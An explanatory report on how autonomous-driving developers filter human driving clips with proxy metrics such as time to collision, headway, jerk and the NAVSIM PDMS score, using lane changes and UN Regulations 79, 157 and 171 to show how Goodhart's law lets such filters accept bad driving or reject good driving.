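# Proxy metrics for selecting training data in autonomous driving, and how they can be gamed

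## Why is driving data filtered, and what is a proxy metric?

Many autonomous driving systems learn from recordings of people driving. A developer gathers recordings from a fleet of cars, cuts them into clips of a few seconds and uses the clips to train a planner, the part that decides the car's path and speed. People also speed and tailgate, and a planner that learns from them picks up those habits, so developers try to remove the bad driving before training. Nobody can watch millions of clips, so developers sort them using quantities a computer can calculate, such as how hard the car braked or how close it came to another vehicle. Each of these is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that a developer uses in place of a judgement about the driving itself. These metrics can miss bad driving, such as an inconsiderate lane change in which the driver doesn't brake hard or touch anything.

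### Learning by copying

Imitation learning trains a planner to reproduce what the recorded driver did in each situation. For example, a clip might show a driver moving one lane to the left on a motorway. The training program gives the planner the camera images and the car's speed at one instant, and the planner outputs a path for the next few seconds. The program then measures how far that path is from the one the driver took, and adjusts the planner's internal parameters slightly so that its next attempt is closer. After enough repetitions over enough clips, the planner responds to situations roughly as the drivers did.

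Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, describe the most direct form of this, behaviour cloning, as the minimisation of an average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\, \ell(\pi_\theta(s), a)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is what the driver did, $\pi_\theta(s)$ is what the planner with parameters $\theta$ would do, and $\ell$ measures the distance between $a$ and $\pi_\theta(s)$. The expression has no term for whether $a$ was a good action. If the driver squeezed into a six-metre gap, the planner lowers its loss by doing the same.

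Real datasets contain plenty of such material. nuPlan is a public dataset with over 1,300 hours of human driving from four cities. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) reports speeding in more than 10% of nuPlan's training scenes. Some scenes also have a critically low time to collision, which is the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In the paper's case study of one scene, the human driver broke the speed limit, and so did two planners trained only on human driving. We would expect this from the loss, but one scene is not enough to estimate how often it happens.

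Cloning a policy from demonstrations copies some flaws more than others. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) spoiled 40% of the demonstrations for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. When the spoiled demonstrations dropped the object on the way, the cloned policy succeeded in 36.0% of its attempts, compared with 62.7% for a policy trained only on clean demonstrations. Bedi explains that cloning averages the demonstrations, so shaky movements scattered around the correct one largely cancel, while a specific wrong action at a specific moment remains however much data one adds. Milder defects still lowered the success rate by about 17 percentage points, but some of them, such as recordings that broke off halfway, were more than shakiness. This was a toy task with three random seeds, so the numbers do not carry over to driving, though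 the reasoning probably does. A large collection of driving data should mostly average out unsteady steering, but not a bad habit that many drivers share, such as pulling back in too soon after overtaking.

Some driving habits are close to universal. InsideEVs reported that Ashok Elluswamy, who directs AI at Tesla, said at a demonstration of version 12 of the company's Full Self-Driving software that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Tesla had trained the system specially to obey the signs, and Elon Musk said that regulators had insisted on it. The figure is a company's remark about its own data, but even if the true share is fifty times higher, a faithful copy of the typical driver would roll through. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety evidence for a European approval, describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans", which requires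 somebody to decide which driving qualifies.

### Three jobs of data selection

Developers also select training data for reasons unrelated to how well anyone drove, and the literature uses the same terms whatever the reason. One reason is that the data is repetitive. Most drives, as Chen and colleagues note, are uninteresting stretches of following a lane. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, say that collections for driving and similar physical tasks can reach hundreds of millions of hours, more than anyone can efficiently train on. Pruning near-duplicates saves computing time, ideally without losing anything useful.

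Another reason is rarity. *AXE* (2026), a technical report on an entry to a simulated driving challenge, describes a choice of 1,400 clips. The team first looked for situations that its existing data lacked, rare lane changes among them, and after an initial round of training it looked for clips that resembled the planner's failures. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, condense this sort of search into a value for each scenario $s$:

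$$V(s) = w_r R(s) + w_u U(s|\theta) + w_d D(s|\mathcal{D}_{train})$$

$R$ measures the scenario's physical danger, $U$ the planner's uncertainty about it, and $D$ its distance from the data already in the training set; the $w$'s are weights. No term depends on how well the human drove, although Xu and colleagues warn elsewhere in the survey that demonstrations may contain suboptimal behaviour. A reckless cut-in is dangerous and unusual, so it scores high, and a developer who selected lane changes by $V$ alone could end up with many bad ones.

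The rest of this report is mainly about excluding bad driving, which, unlike finding rare scenes, requires judging the driver. The two goals can conflict. Planners that learn by imitation suffer from covariate shift, in which a small error puts the car in a situation the recorded drivers never encountered, so the planner has no example of how to recover. A developer who deletes every clip with a close call also deletes examples of drivers recovering. *SCIZOR* (2025), a robot-learning method, filters for quality and repetition separately. One module discards segments whose estimated task progress falls below a threshold, and another removes frames that look too much like others.

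### From a judgement to a set of clips

The target behaviour is what a careful person would look for when sorting clips by hand, for example lane changes that don't force the driver behind to slow down. A computer cannot measure this directly from a recording, so the developer chooses a proxy metric that tends to correlate with it, such as the lowest time to collision with any nearby vehicle during the clip. The developer also sets a threshold, say two seconds. The clips that stay above it form the selected set, and the planner trains on those. The metric and threshold together make up the filter.

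*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) expresses the same arrangement in symbols. We care about a goal $G(s)$ but cannot act on it directly, so we calculate a proxy $M(s)$ and keep $s$ whenever $M(s) \geq c$, where $c$ is a cutoff.

*FeaXDrive2* (2026) uses a filter of this kind. It gives its planner extra training on scenes where the planner crashes or nearly crashes, with a human demonstration as the example to follow. The demonstration must get full marks for avoiding collisions, staying on drivable road and time to collision. It must also make at least half as much progress as the base planner did, presumably because a car could avoid collisions by not moving. The filter removed thirteen collision scenes and twelve near-collision scenes whose demonstrations failed these tests.

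The metric can also be a trained model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes "Critic" models that analyse driving logs, pick out problematic scenes and give feedback on driving quality. Waymo (2026) says its Critic should catch problems with traffic-law compliance and braking comfort, among other things. Such a model's rating may come closer to a careful judge's assessment than a formula does, but it is still a proxy for that assessment.

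Any filter makes two kinds of error. A false accept is a clip that shows the unwanted behaviour but passes the filter. Suppose a driver doing 100 km/h on a motorway moves one lane to the left, leaving six metres between her rear bumper and the car behind, which is travelling at the same speed. Six metres is about a fifth of a second, and the driver behind has to drop back. But the gap was not closing, so the time to collision has no finite value and the filter keeps the clip. A false reject is a clip of good driving that the filter discards. Suppose the same driver later changes lanes with plenty of room all round, and a lorry ahead brakes without warning. She reacts at once, but the time to collision briefly drops to 1.8 seconds, and the filter discards the clip.

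Raising the threshold to three seconds would remove more bad lane changes, but also more good ones. The six-metre gap would pass at any threshold because the metric does not detect it. A developer can reduce some errors by changing the threshold, but errors like this one need a different metric.

### Goodhart's law

Proxies also tend to get worse the more heavily they are used for selection. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Gentle braking and considerate driving may go together across an ordinary set of clips, but by Goodhart's law they may go together much less among clips that a developer has picked for gentle braking. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways this can happen into four types, which often occur together.

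Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, and nobody can avoid it. The metric equals the goal plus some noise, $M = G + \text{noise}$, so selecting clips with high $M$ also selects clips whose noise happens to be high. If the goal and the noise both follow bell curves of the same width around zero, clips with $M = 2$ have an average $G$ of only 1. For example, selecting the clips with the gentlest braking picks drivers who were looking well ahead, but also drivers who just had an empty road.

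In extremal Goodhart, very high values of the metric come from conditions unlike the ones where it used to work. Selecting for moderately long gaps favours patient drivers, but selecting only the longest gaps in the collection brings in deserted roads at night and drivers who stayed behind a slow lorry and never changed lanes.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes in a way that changes the metric without affecting the goal. For example, if a developer smooths every recorded trace before scoring it, the measured jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) falls across the collection, but the cars' actual ride was just as rough as before.

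Adversarial Goodhart involves other people who have their own goals. If a haulage firm pays a bonus for few hard brakes, some of its drivers will drive through late amber lights to avoid braking hard. Manheim and Garrabrant class incentives of this kind as cobra effects, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes.

Gaming here means a rise in the metric without the improvement it stands for. It doesn't have to be intentional. The driver who wants the bonus knows what he is doing, the developer with the smoothing routine may not, and a training process has no intentions, but all of them can raise the metric without improving the driving.

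### Filtering once and optimising against a metric

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that selection alone can produce regressional and extremal effects, whereas causal effects require an intervention. When a developer runs a filter once over an archive of human recordings, the driving has already happened, so nobody braked softly to score well unless they had some reason to care about the metric at the time. The filter can still let bad clips through because of noise, a blind spot or a threshold that is too extreme, but these errors don't change in response to the filter, and a person can count them in a sample of the selected clips.

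An optimiser keeps producing new driving as long as the score goes up. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) describes a planner trained with rule-based metrics as its reward and no human demonstrations. Training covers nearly all the driving actions available to the car, and the paper presents the planner's ability to learn trajectories that human experts rarely provide as an advantage. Those trajectories also have the least human driving to check the metric against.

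Experiments by Tang and colleagues show how a metric can work differently as a filter than as a training target. Their reward is zero if the car collides or leaves the drivable area, and otherwise adds up points for comfort, speed compliance and progress. If this formula were used as a filter, it would discard every clip with a collision. But when they used it as the target for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, the overall simulation score rose from 85.61 to 88.65 while the collision-avoidance component fell from 94.83 to 93.87. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to the training method, which samples trajectories in groups and rescales the rewards within each group. As a result, a rare group with a crash in it counted about as much as a safe group with small differences in comfort. When they replaced the rescaling, with the reward still zero for any collision, collision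 avoidance rose to 97.32.

Some methods fall in between. Dimlioglu and colleagues sort the archive into clusters (by city, in their main experiments) and use small pilot runs to estimate how much additional clips from each cluster would raise a composite driving score. They then add clips one at a time from whichever cluster has the largest estimated gain. This matched the results of training on the full dataset with 42% fewer clips. The method doesn't change the recordings, so no driver has gamed anything, but it shifts the mixture towards whatever the composite score rewards. Because the same score is used to measure success, the result is good evidence of efficiency but little evidence about any aspect of driving that the score leaves out.

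## What makes a lane change undesirable?

The decision to change lanes can itself be wrong, because there is no reason for it or because the new lane is for oncoming traffic. The driver can also pick too small a gap, signal late, steer roughly, or stop halfway and drift back. The person who suffers is often in another car. A filter for lane changes has to approximate a judgement about all of this.

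The most detailed written versions of that judgement are in regulations for automated and driver-assistance systems. The EU, Japan and other parties to a 1958 UN agreement approve vehicles under shared regulations, three of which cover lane changes. UN Regulation 79 covers steering systems, including those that change lanes at the driver's request. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the vehicle until they hand control back to the driver. Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and brake while a driver supervises. None of these regulations binds human drivers or applies in the United States, but they give numbers for things a driving instructor would judge by feel.

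### The decision

Under Regulation 171 (EUR-Lex), a system may propose a lane change to the driver only if there is a "justifiable reason". Regulation 157 (UNECE) gives examples: the car cannot continue in its lane, a slower vehicle is in the way, or traffic rules require the move. A needless lane change is usually a mild fault. Needless changes on an empty motorway inconvenience nobody, but a planner that learns to make them will also do so in traffic. The reason matters more when no driver has approved the move. An adopted amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), extends Regulation 171 to manoeuvres that the system starts by itself.

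Illegal decisions are more serious. Regulation 171 forbids a lane change into a lane meant for oncoming traffic, and a system may not propose crossing a line that drivers may not cross.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into such allegations about Tesla's Full Self-Driving. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 3 December, lists 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 reports filed under the agency's crash-reporting order. They allege that cars using the system drove or tried to drive through red lights, entered opposing lanes, and tried to enter roads marked with wrong-way signs. They also allege that cars at junctions went straight on from turn-only lanes or turned from lanes marked for going straight. NHTSA's definition of the alleged defect also includes violations at railway crossings and failure to warn the driver in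 time of what the car was about to do.

These are allegations. The case was a preliminary evaluation, and in the letter NHTSA asked Tesla for data without making any finding. Calculating a rate from the 80 reports would require the distance driven with the system engaged, which NHTSA also requested for each month.

If the allegations are accurate, a metric based on braking or on distance to other vehicles would not flag many of the manoeuvres. A car that turns left from a straight-on lane at an empty junction doesn't brake hard or come close to anyone. A filter can detect the manoeuvre only by comparing the car's path with the lane markings, signs and signals.

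### The gap

The gap to the car behind in the new lane is the part of a lane change that the UN rules treat most precisely. Regulation 171 limits how hard the lane change may force that car to brake. Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, write this limit as a critical distance, which echoes the one in Regulation 79:

$$d = (v_r - v)\,t + \frac{(v_r - v)^2}{2a} + v\,t_G$$

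Here $v_r$ is the speed of the car behind and $v$ is the speed of the car changing lanes. For a time $t$, the driver behind does not brake, and the gap shrinks. The driver then brakes at $a$ = 3 m/s² until the speeds match, and the middle term is the distance the gap shrinks during this braking. A gap of $t_G$ = 1 second must remain at the end.

Regulation 171 sets $t$ at 0.4 seconds if the system has had the full width of the approaching vehicle in view for at least a second beforehand, and at 1.4 seconds otherwise. Suppose a car at 100 km/h moves in front of one doing 130 km/h. The required distance is 51 metres with the longer reaction time and 43 metres with the shorter. If both cars are doing 100 km/h, the first two terms are zero and the required distance is 28 metres. The driver in the earlier example who left six metres would therefore clearly fail, although her time to collision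 had no finite value.

The 3 m/s² figure is an upper limit, so a lane change that stays just within it isn't necessarily a good one. Under Regulation 157, the car should aim not to make an approaching vehicle slow down at all, particularly when the change isn't urgent, as in ordinary overtaking. It may make the vehicle behind brake only where traffic makes this necessary, and then at no more than 3 m/s². Regulation 171 has a similar provision for lane changes that the driver confirms. A developer who used 3 m/s² as a filter threshold would keep many lane changes that the regulations discourage.

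A car behind may also be too far away for the sensors to detect. If they detect none, Regulation 171 assumes that one is approaching just beyond their range, at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. Regulation 79 requires a rear range of at least 55 metres, according to a clause on Law Insider. By the formula above, with the shorter reaction time, a car with only that range would have to be doing about 85 km/h before it could start a lane change on a 130 km/h road. A supplement to Regulation 157, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, goes further and limits regular lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle an approaching vehicle's speed. Similarly, if the rear camera used for a training clip has a range of 40 metres, the absence of a visible car behind doesn't prove that the lane change was considerate.

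Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, makes a harsher assumption. In the UN formula, the car that changes lanes holds its speed afterwards. In RSS it might brake as hard as it can at any moment, and the car behind must still be able to stop without hitting it:

$$d_{min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{acc}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a_{acc})^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}} \,\right]_+$$

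The car behind travels at $v_r$ and the car in front at $v_f$. The car behind may accelerate at up to $a_{acc}$ during the response time $\rho$, and then it brakes at no less than $b_{min}$. The car in front brakes at no more than $b_{max}$. The bracket with the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

For example, both cars might be travelling at 100 km/h when the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². If the car behind takes one second to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that second and then brakes at 4 m/s², the safe distance under RSS is 91 metres, more than three times the UN figure. If the car behind brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls to 54 metres. These values are only illustrations. RSS does not specify them, so whether a particular cut-in counts as unsafe depends heavily on who sets them.

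RSS also assigns responsibility for danger. Normally the driver behind must keep a safe distance. But RSS counts two cars as in danger only when they are too close both lengthways and sideways, so a driver who changes lanes when the lengthways distance is already too short has created the danger. Most people would assign blame for a cut-in the same way.

### Signalling, steering and finishing

Regulation 171 requires the indicator to run for at least three seconds before the car starts to move sideways, unless national law allows less and other road users still get enough notice. A driver who switches it on while crossing the line gives others no time to react. An indicator that runs for half a minute is confusing, and the system must begin the movement within seven seconds unless national traffic rules allow longer.

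Once the car is moving sideways, Regulation 171 limits lateral acceleration to 1.5 m/s² beyond what the road's curvature produces. Regulation 157 has a target of 1 m/s². Zhang's student report, *A Comparative Study on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models for Detecting Sudden Lane Changes*, labelled lane changes abnormal when lateral acceleration exceeded 1.3 m/s² in either direction, which was one standard deviation in the data. A lane change at 1.4 m/s² would be abnormal by Zhang's label and above Regulation 157's target, but within Regulation 171's limit.

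A lane change is also undesirable if the driver takes a short gap and then brakes for the traffic ahead, because the driver behind has to slow down twice. Regulation 171 limits planned braking during the lane change to 2 m/s². If the lane change leaves the car behind with too little headway, the system must not brake harder for at least two seconds afterwards, unless the road or other traffic requires it.

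A hesitant lane change can disrupt traffic even if the driver never takes a small gap or steers sharply. Suppose he indicates, drifts onto the line, sees a van, drifts back, and tries again ten seconds later. Drivers in both lanes have to slow down because they can't tell where he is going. The UN rules address this by requiring a system to aim for one continuous movement and to finish without undue delay. Regulation 157 does allow a car to abandon a lane change if the situation requires it. The car should then steer back into its original lane if traffic permits, and must end up in a single lane. Turning back for a motorcycle that appeared late is good driving, even if a better look beforehand would have avoided the attempt.

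Repeated lane changes are harder to judge. Weaving through traffic to gain a few car lengths is plainly undesirable, and Regulation 157 requires each of several consecutive lane changes to look like a separate manoeuvre to the traffic behind. But the road layout can also lead drivers to change lanes repeatedly. Zhang's data came from drone video of a weaving segment on a US expressway, where traffic joining the road crosses the paths of traffic leaving it. Of 592 vehicles, 267 changed lanes, and 170 of those, nearly two thirds, did so more than once. It is unlikely that so many were driving badly. Many were probably just trying to reach an exit, and a filter that discarded vehicles with several lane changes would remove much of the ordinary driving at such places.

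### When context reverses the verdict

Suppose a ladder falls off a lorry and the driver behind swerves abruptly into the next lane, which is empty. She is right to swerve, even though she doesn't signal for three seconds first and the lateral acceleration is well beyond any of the limits above. The smooth move into a six-metre gap was wrong, even though it stays within every one of those limits on steering.

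Zhang's label is backwards in both cases. The report then tested how well three anomaly-detection algorithms could find the abnormal lane changes, and the best agreed with the labels 94% of the time. Since the labels came from a threshold on lateral acceleration, this agreement mainly shows that an algorithm can recover such a threshold from motion data. It is little evidence that the algorithm can recognise bad driving.

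Under Regulation 171, whether a car may cross into another lane depends partly on what is in its way. It may cross to get around a stationary obstacle, such as debris or a parked vehicle, if there is enough space and time and no oncoming vehicle would stop it from getting back. It may not cross into an oncoming lane to pass general traffic moving at an appropriate speed, even though the car's path could be identical in both cases.

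Regulation 157 has a narrower exception that lets a car move partly into the next lane to get around an obstacle, but only if an ordinary lane change isn't possible. It also lets a car leave its lane to open a corridor for an ambulance where national rules require it or other drivers commonly do it.

Clips can be hard for a developer to sort because the reason for a manoeuvre may lie outside the recording. If a driver swerves to avoid a ladder in the road and the clip starts only a second earlier, another car may already be hiding the ladder, and the developer will see only a driver wrenching the wheel. Developers often need more footage to judge the decision to swerve than to judge the steering.

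### Assisted lane changes on a real motorway

Mattas and colleagues compared lane changes by cars on sale in the United States with such rules. In autumn 2024, they drove six cars with driver assistance for a week in ordinary traffic on a four-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville. Each car carried a safety driver, at least one passenger who took notes, accurate positioning equipment and three cameras. They identified 692 lane changes, some manual and some assisted. One car could not perform assisted lane changes on that road, so the results on assisted steering cover the other five.

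Each assisted system produced nearly the same sideways movement in every lane change, whatever the car's forward speed, while human drivers varied much more. Four of the five systems changed lanes more gently than people did. The exception, car D, finished in about five seconds, while the other systems took seven or more, and its peak sideways speed was about 50% higher than theirs. Nobody in car D complained that its lane changes were uncomfortable or unsafe.

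Mattas and colleagues often placed one of their own cars in the target lane as an obstacle to study the effect on other drivers. They recorded 161 lane changes with an instrumented car less than 100 metres behind, enough to assess three of the systems, A, B and C. They checked the gap against the critical distance in Regulation 171, simulated how hard an attentive driver would have to brake, and measured how hard the driver behind actually braked. They counted anything up to 0.5 m/s² as no substantial deceleration, up to 3 m/s² as calm, and anything beyond that as hard.

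Both the human drivers and the systems started some lane changes with less than the critical distance. The cars did not have to meet Regulation 171. Mattas and colleagues also used the 1.4-second reaction time throughout, but the regulation allows 0.4 seconds when the system has had a clear view behind, so some of these gaps might pass with the shorter time. Car C kept the required distance most often, but it still often made the driver behind react.

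One assisted lane change by car A was much worse than the rest. The simulation rated it as hard for the car behind, whose driver did brake at more than 3 m/s², and people in the cars involved said it was unsafe. The team decided not to repeat it on a public road. Mattas and colleagues argue that such cut-ins probably happen to ordinary users too, because the system behaves so consistently. This is plausible, but we can't estimate how often they happen from a single event.

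In most cases the drivers behind braked less than expected from the rule or the simulation. Mattas and colleagues attribute this to drivers tolerating a short gap for a while after someone moves in, and restoring the distance gradually. The drivers in this study also belonged to the test team and were in communication with the other cars, so they may have reacted more calmly than a surprised ordinary driver would. Gentle braking by the driver behind is therefore weak evidence that the gap was adequate.

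The findings on car D also need care, because it was not among the three cars with enough data on the vehicle behind. Its occupants were happy with its quick lane changes. Passengers can judge whether the steering felt rough, but they are much less able to see how the manoeuvre affected other road users.

### Where reasonable judges disagree

Almost everyone would reject the six-metre gap at motorway speed, or a turn into oncoming traffic. People disagree more about assertive merging in dense traffic. Suppose cars are moving at 60 km/h with 1.5 seconds, or 25 metres, between them. If a 4.5-metre car moves in and leaves the full second behind it that the UN formula requires, about 17 metres, it has less than four metres to the car in front. Under the formula, it can hardly merge unless somebody makes room, and drivers often do that only once the other car has begun to move over.

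Germany raised a version of this problem in 2020, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020). It objected that the critical distance in Regulation 79 ignores the dynamic behaviour of the vehicles and so requires gaps that don't usually occur in some traffic. Germany proposed letting manufacturers specify their own formula as long as they kept to the safety principle, and cited systems already on European roads under exemptions, which it considered safe. That proposal was later superseded, and the UN working party remained divided over a related industry proposal. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists a May 2026 proposal, under formal review, to change the rule on how hard an approaching vehicle may have to brake at speeds up to 60 km/h.

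The argument for assertive merging is that timid merging also causes problems. A driver who waits for a perfect gap may have to stop at the end of the slip road, then join fast traffic from a standstill with a queue behind him. A car that changes lanes quickly also spends less time across two lanes. Mattas and colleagues suggest that car D's developer reasoned similarly and wanted the car to move as soon as it was safe, before the situation could change.

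However, Mattas and colleagues point out that in traffic close to congestion, even calm braking can set off a wave of slowing that gets stronger as it passes back through the line of cars. The driver who merged never sees the result, and a clip of a few seconds won't show it either. A traffic engineer may therefore count a merge as a disturbance even if someone judging only the two cars involved may call it ordinary cooperation.

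The Nashville data are less informative about this dispute than their size suggests, because the team's processing kept only lane changes with a single uninterrupted sideways movement. This removed many double lane changes and some manual ones in which the driver moved over in steps to negotiate for space. Drivers often negotiate this way when merging in dense traffic, and these are the cases where judges are most likely to disagree about whether a driver was pushy or sensible.

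## Which measurements stand in for that judgement?

Developers calculate most proxy metrics for lane changes from recorded positions and speeds. Some measure how close the car came to other vehicles, and others measure how roughly it moved. Composite scores combine several of these metrics, and learned metrics come from a model fitted to data. A program first has to find the lane change in the recording, and an error there affects every later measurement.

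### Finding the lane change

The simplest method compares the car's position with a lane map and records when the car's centre crosses a boundary. It records only that moment, while the UN rules mostly concern what happens before and after it. The method can also miss a driver who drifts onto the line and goes back, because the car's centre may never cross it.

Sideways speed can mark the start and end of a lane change. *An Intention-Driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-Traffic Environments* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches backwards and forwards from the moment of highest sideways speed until the speed falls below 0.2. The paper gives no unit, but it is probably metres per second. *Learning Risk Level Set Parameters from Data Sets for Safer Driving* (Pierson, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) uses any sideways speed above 0.5 m/s as a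 rough sign of lane changing.

The choice of cut-off matters. Suppose a car moves $W$ = 3.5 metres sideways in $T$ = 6 seconds along a smooth S-shaped path:

$$y(t) = W\left[\frac{t}{T} - \frac{1}{2\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi t}{T}\right]$$

During the lane change, the vehicle's sideways speed rises from zero to 1.17 m/s at the halfway point, then falls back to zero. The lane change appears to last 4.4 seconds with a cut-off of 0.2 m/s, but only 3.3 seconds with a cut-off of 0.5 m/s.

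With the higher cut-off, the program places the start 1.4 seconds too late. A driver who indicated for only 1.7 seconds before moving would appear to have indicated for 3.1, enough to meet the three-second rule in Regulation 171. The late start can also make a sufficient gap behind the driver look too small. If a car behind is approaching 30 km/h faster, the gap shrinks by 11 metres in those 1.4 seconds. A driver who started with a gap of 50 metres, which is enough under the UN formula with the shorter reaction time, would appear to have started with only 39.

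A time window can exclude brief touches of the line. *Classifying Driver Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Cheung, Bera and colleagues, 2018) counts a lane change only if the car stays in the new lane for at least $k$ seconds. A large $k$ also excludes drivers who cross over, change their minds and return.

Data cleaning can also remove weaving and hesitant drivers, much as it removed some stepwise lane changes from the Nashville data. Qiu and colleagues kept only vehicles with exactly one lane change and at least ten seconds of recording before and after it, which left 307 lane changes from a Californian motorway. They also smoothed the paths with a five-second rolling median, which erases any swerve out and back that lasts less than about 2.5 seconds.

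### Gaps and closing speeds

Four common measures describe the gap between two vehicles. For the car behind in the new lane, let $d$ be the gap in metres, $v_r$ the speed of the car behind and $v$ the speed of the car that changes lanes:

$$TTC = \frac{d}{v_r - v} \qquad \text{headway} = \frac{d}{v_r} \qquad DRAC = \frac{(v_r - v)^2}{2d} \qquad PET = t_{arrive} - t_{leave}$$

DRAC, the deceleration rate to avoid a crash, is the constant braking, in m/s², that the car behind would need to just match the speed of the car ahead before touching it. TTC and DRAC apply only while the gap is closing. PET, post-encroachment time, is the time in seconds between one car leaving a piece of road and the other reaching it. The table gives all four measures for three lane changes at 100 km/h.

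| | 6 m gap, car behind at 100 km/h | 25 m gap, car behind at 130 km/h | 55 m gap, car behind at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | no finite value | 3.0 s | 6.6 s |
| Time headway | 0.22 s | 0.69 s | 1.52 s |
| DRAC | 0 | 1.4 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² |
| PET, if the car behind holds its speed | 0.22 s | 0.69 s | 1.52 s |
| Gap required by the UN formula | 28 m | 43 or 51 m | 43 or 51 m |

Time-to-collision (TTC) is useful when a faster car approaches from behind, or when the driver changing lanes closes on someone ahead. It does not flag a short gap between cars travelling at the same speed. It is also ambiguous early in the lane change, when the two cars are still in different lanes. A program can calculate TTC as though both cars were already in the same lane. If the program instead extends each car's current heading, it may find no collision course until the car changing lanes is well into the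 new lane.

Headway describes the situation after the car has moved in and does flag the six-metre gap, but it doesn't measure how fast the gap is closing. A car doing 130 km/h, 36 metres behind another, has a headway of one second whether the car ahead is doing 100 km/h or 60 km/h. The TTC is 4.3 seconds in the first case and 1.9 seconds in the second.

DRAC measures how hard the driver behind must brake to avoid a collision after the lane change. The middle term of the UN formula is the DRAC equation solved for distance. The 25-metre gap passes a DRAC limit of 3 m/s² but fails the UN rule because of the formula's other two terms. DRAC also equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so a fixed TTC threshold is more lenient at high closing speeds. At a TTC of three seconds, a closing speed of 30 km/h requires braking at 1.4 m/s², and 80 km/h requires 3.7 m/s².

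PET is calculated from the cars' actual movements. It suits paths that cross, as when a car turns in front of oncoming traffic at a junction. In a lane change, it can't be calculated until the car behind reaches the stretch of road that the other car has just left, and an abandoned lane change may never produce a value. PET can also hide an emergency, because a driver behind who brakes hard arrives later, and the longer PET makes the lane change look safer.

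None of the four measurements shows whether the driver had a reason to change lanes, whether she signalled, or whether she could legally enter the lane.

### How roughly the car moved

Lateral acceleration is the rate at which sideways speed changes, in m/s², and lateral jerk is the rate at which that acceleration changes, in m/s³:

$$a_y = \frac{dv_y}{dt} \qquad j_y = \frac{da_y}{dt}$$

For the S-shaped path, the peak sideways acceleration is $2\pi W/T^2$ and the peak jerk is $4\pi^2 W/T^3$. The six-second lane change reaches 0.61 m/s² and 0.64 m/s³. Doing it in three seconds quadruples the acceleration to 2.4 m/s² and raises the jerk eightfold to 5.1 m/s³. Jerk therefore distinguishes sudden from smooth steering more sharply than acceleration does. Both measure only the sideways movement, and neither depends on the gap.

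Lateral acceleration has to be corrected for the road's curvature first, because a car that stays in its lane at 100 km/h on a bend with a radius of 800 metres already has a lateral acceleration of almost 1 m/s².

Longitudinal jerk is the same calculation along the direction of travel. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, take its largest absolute value:

$$D_{jerk} = \max_t |j_\parallel(t)|, \qquad j_\parallel(t) = \frac{da_\parallel(t)}{dt}$$

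A driver who goes from no braking to 3 m/s² in half a second produces an average jerk of 6 m/s³. Measuring jerk can reveal a driver who squeezes into a gap and then brakes for the traffic ahead, but it doesn't show that the driver behind had to brake unless the program also calculates jerk for that car.

All of these measures amplify errors in position. When positions are recorded ten times a second, a 10 cm error in one of them changes the calculated acceleration at that moment by 20 m/s². Developers therefore smooth the data, but smoothing also flattens real peaks. The drone data that Zhang used was accurate to about 10 cm, and its lateral accelerations ranged from −6.6 to 6.4 m/s². Some of those extremes may be tracking errors.

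### PDMS, a composite score

A developer who wants one number per clip has to combine measures. The best-known combination in research on end-to-end driving is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS, from the benchmark *NAVSIM* (2024). A planner receives the sensor data from one moment of a recording and commits to a path for four seconds. The benchmark simulates the car following that path while everyone else repeats their recorded movements, and then calculates:

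$$PDMS = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the terms:

- $NC$ (no at-fault collision) is 1 without such a collision, 0.5 after hitting a static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 otherwise.
- $DAC$ (drivable area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area.
- $EP$ (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover.
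- $TTC$ is 1 if the time to collision stays above 0.9 seconds and 0 otherwise.
- $C$ (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, jerk and similar quantities stay within limits derived from human driving.

$NC$ and $DAC$ act as gates, because a zero in either makes the whole score zero. The other three can compensate for one another.

Suppose a planner moves one lane to the left without a collision, stays on the road, makes 80% of the reference progress and passes the TTC and comfort tests. It scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.92. If it fails the comfort test, the score is 0.75, and if it fails the TTC test instead, the score is 0.50. If one corner of the car crosses the edge of the road, the score is 0.

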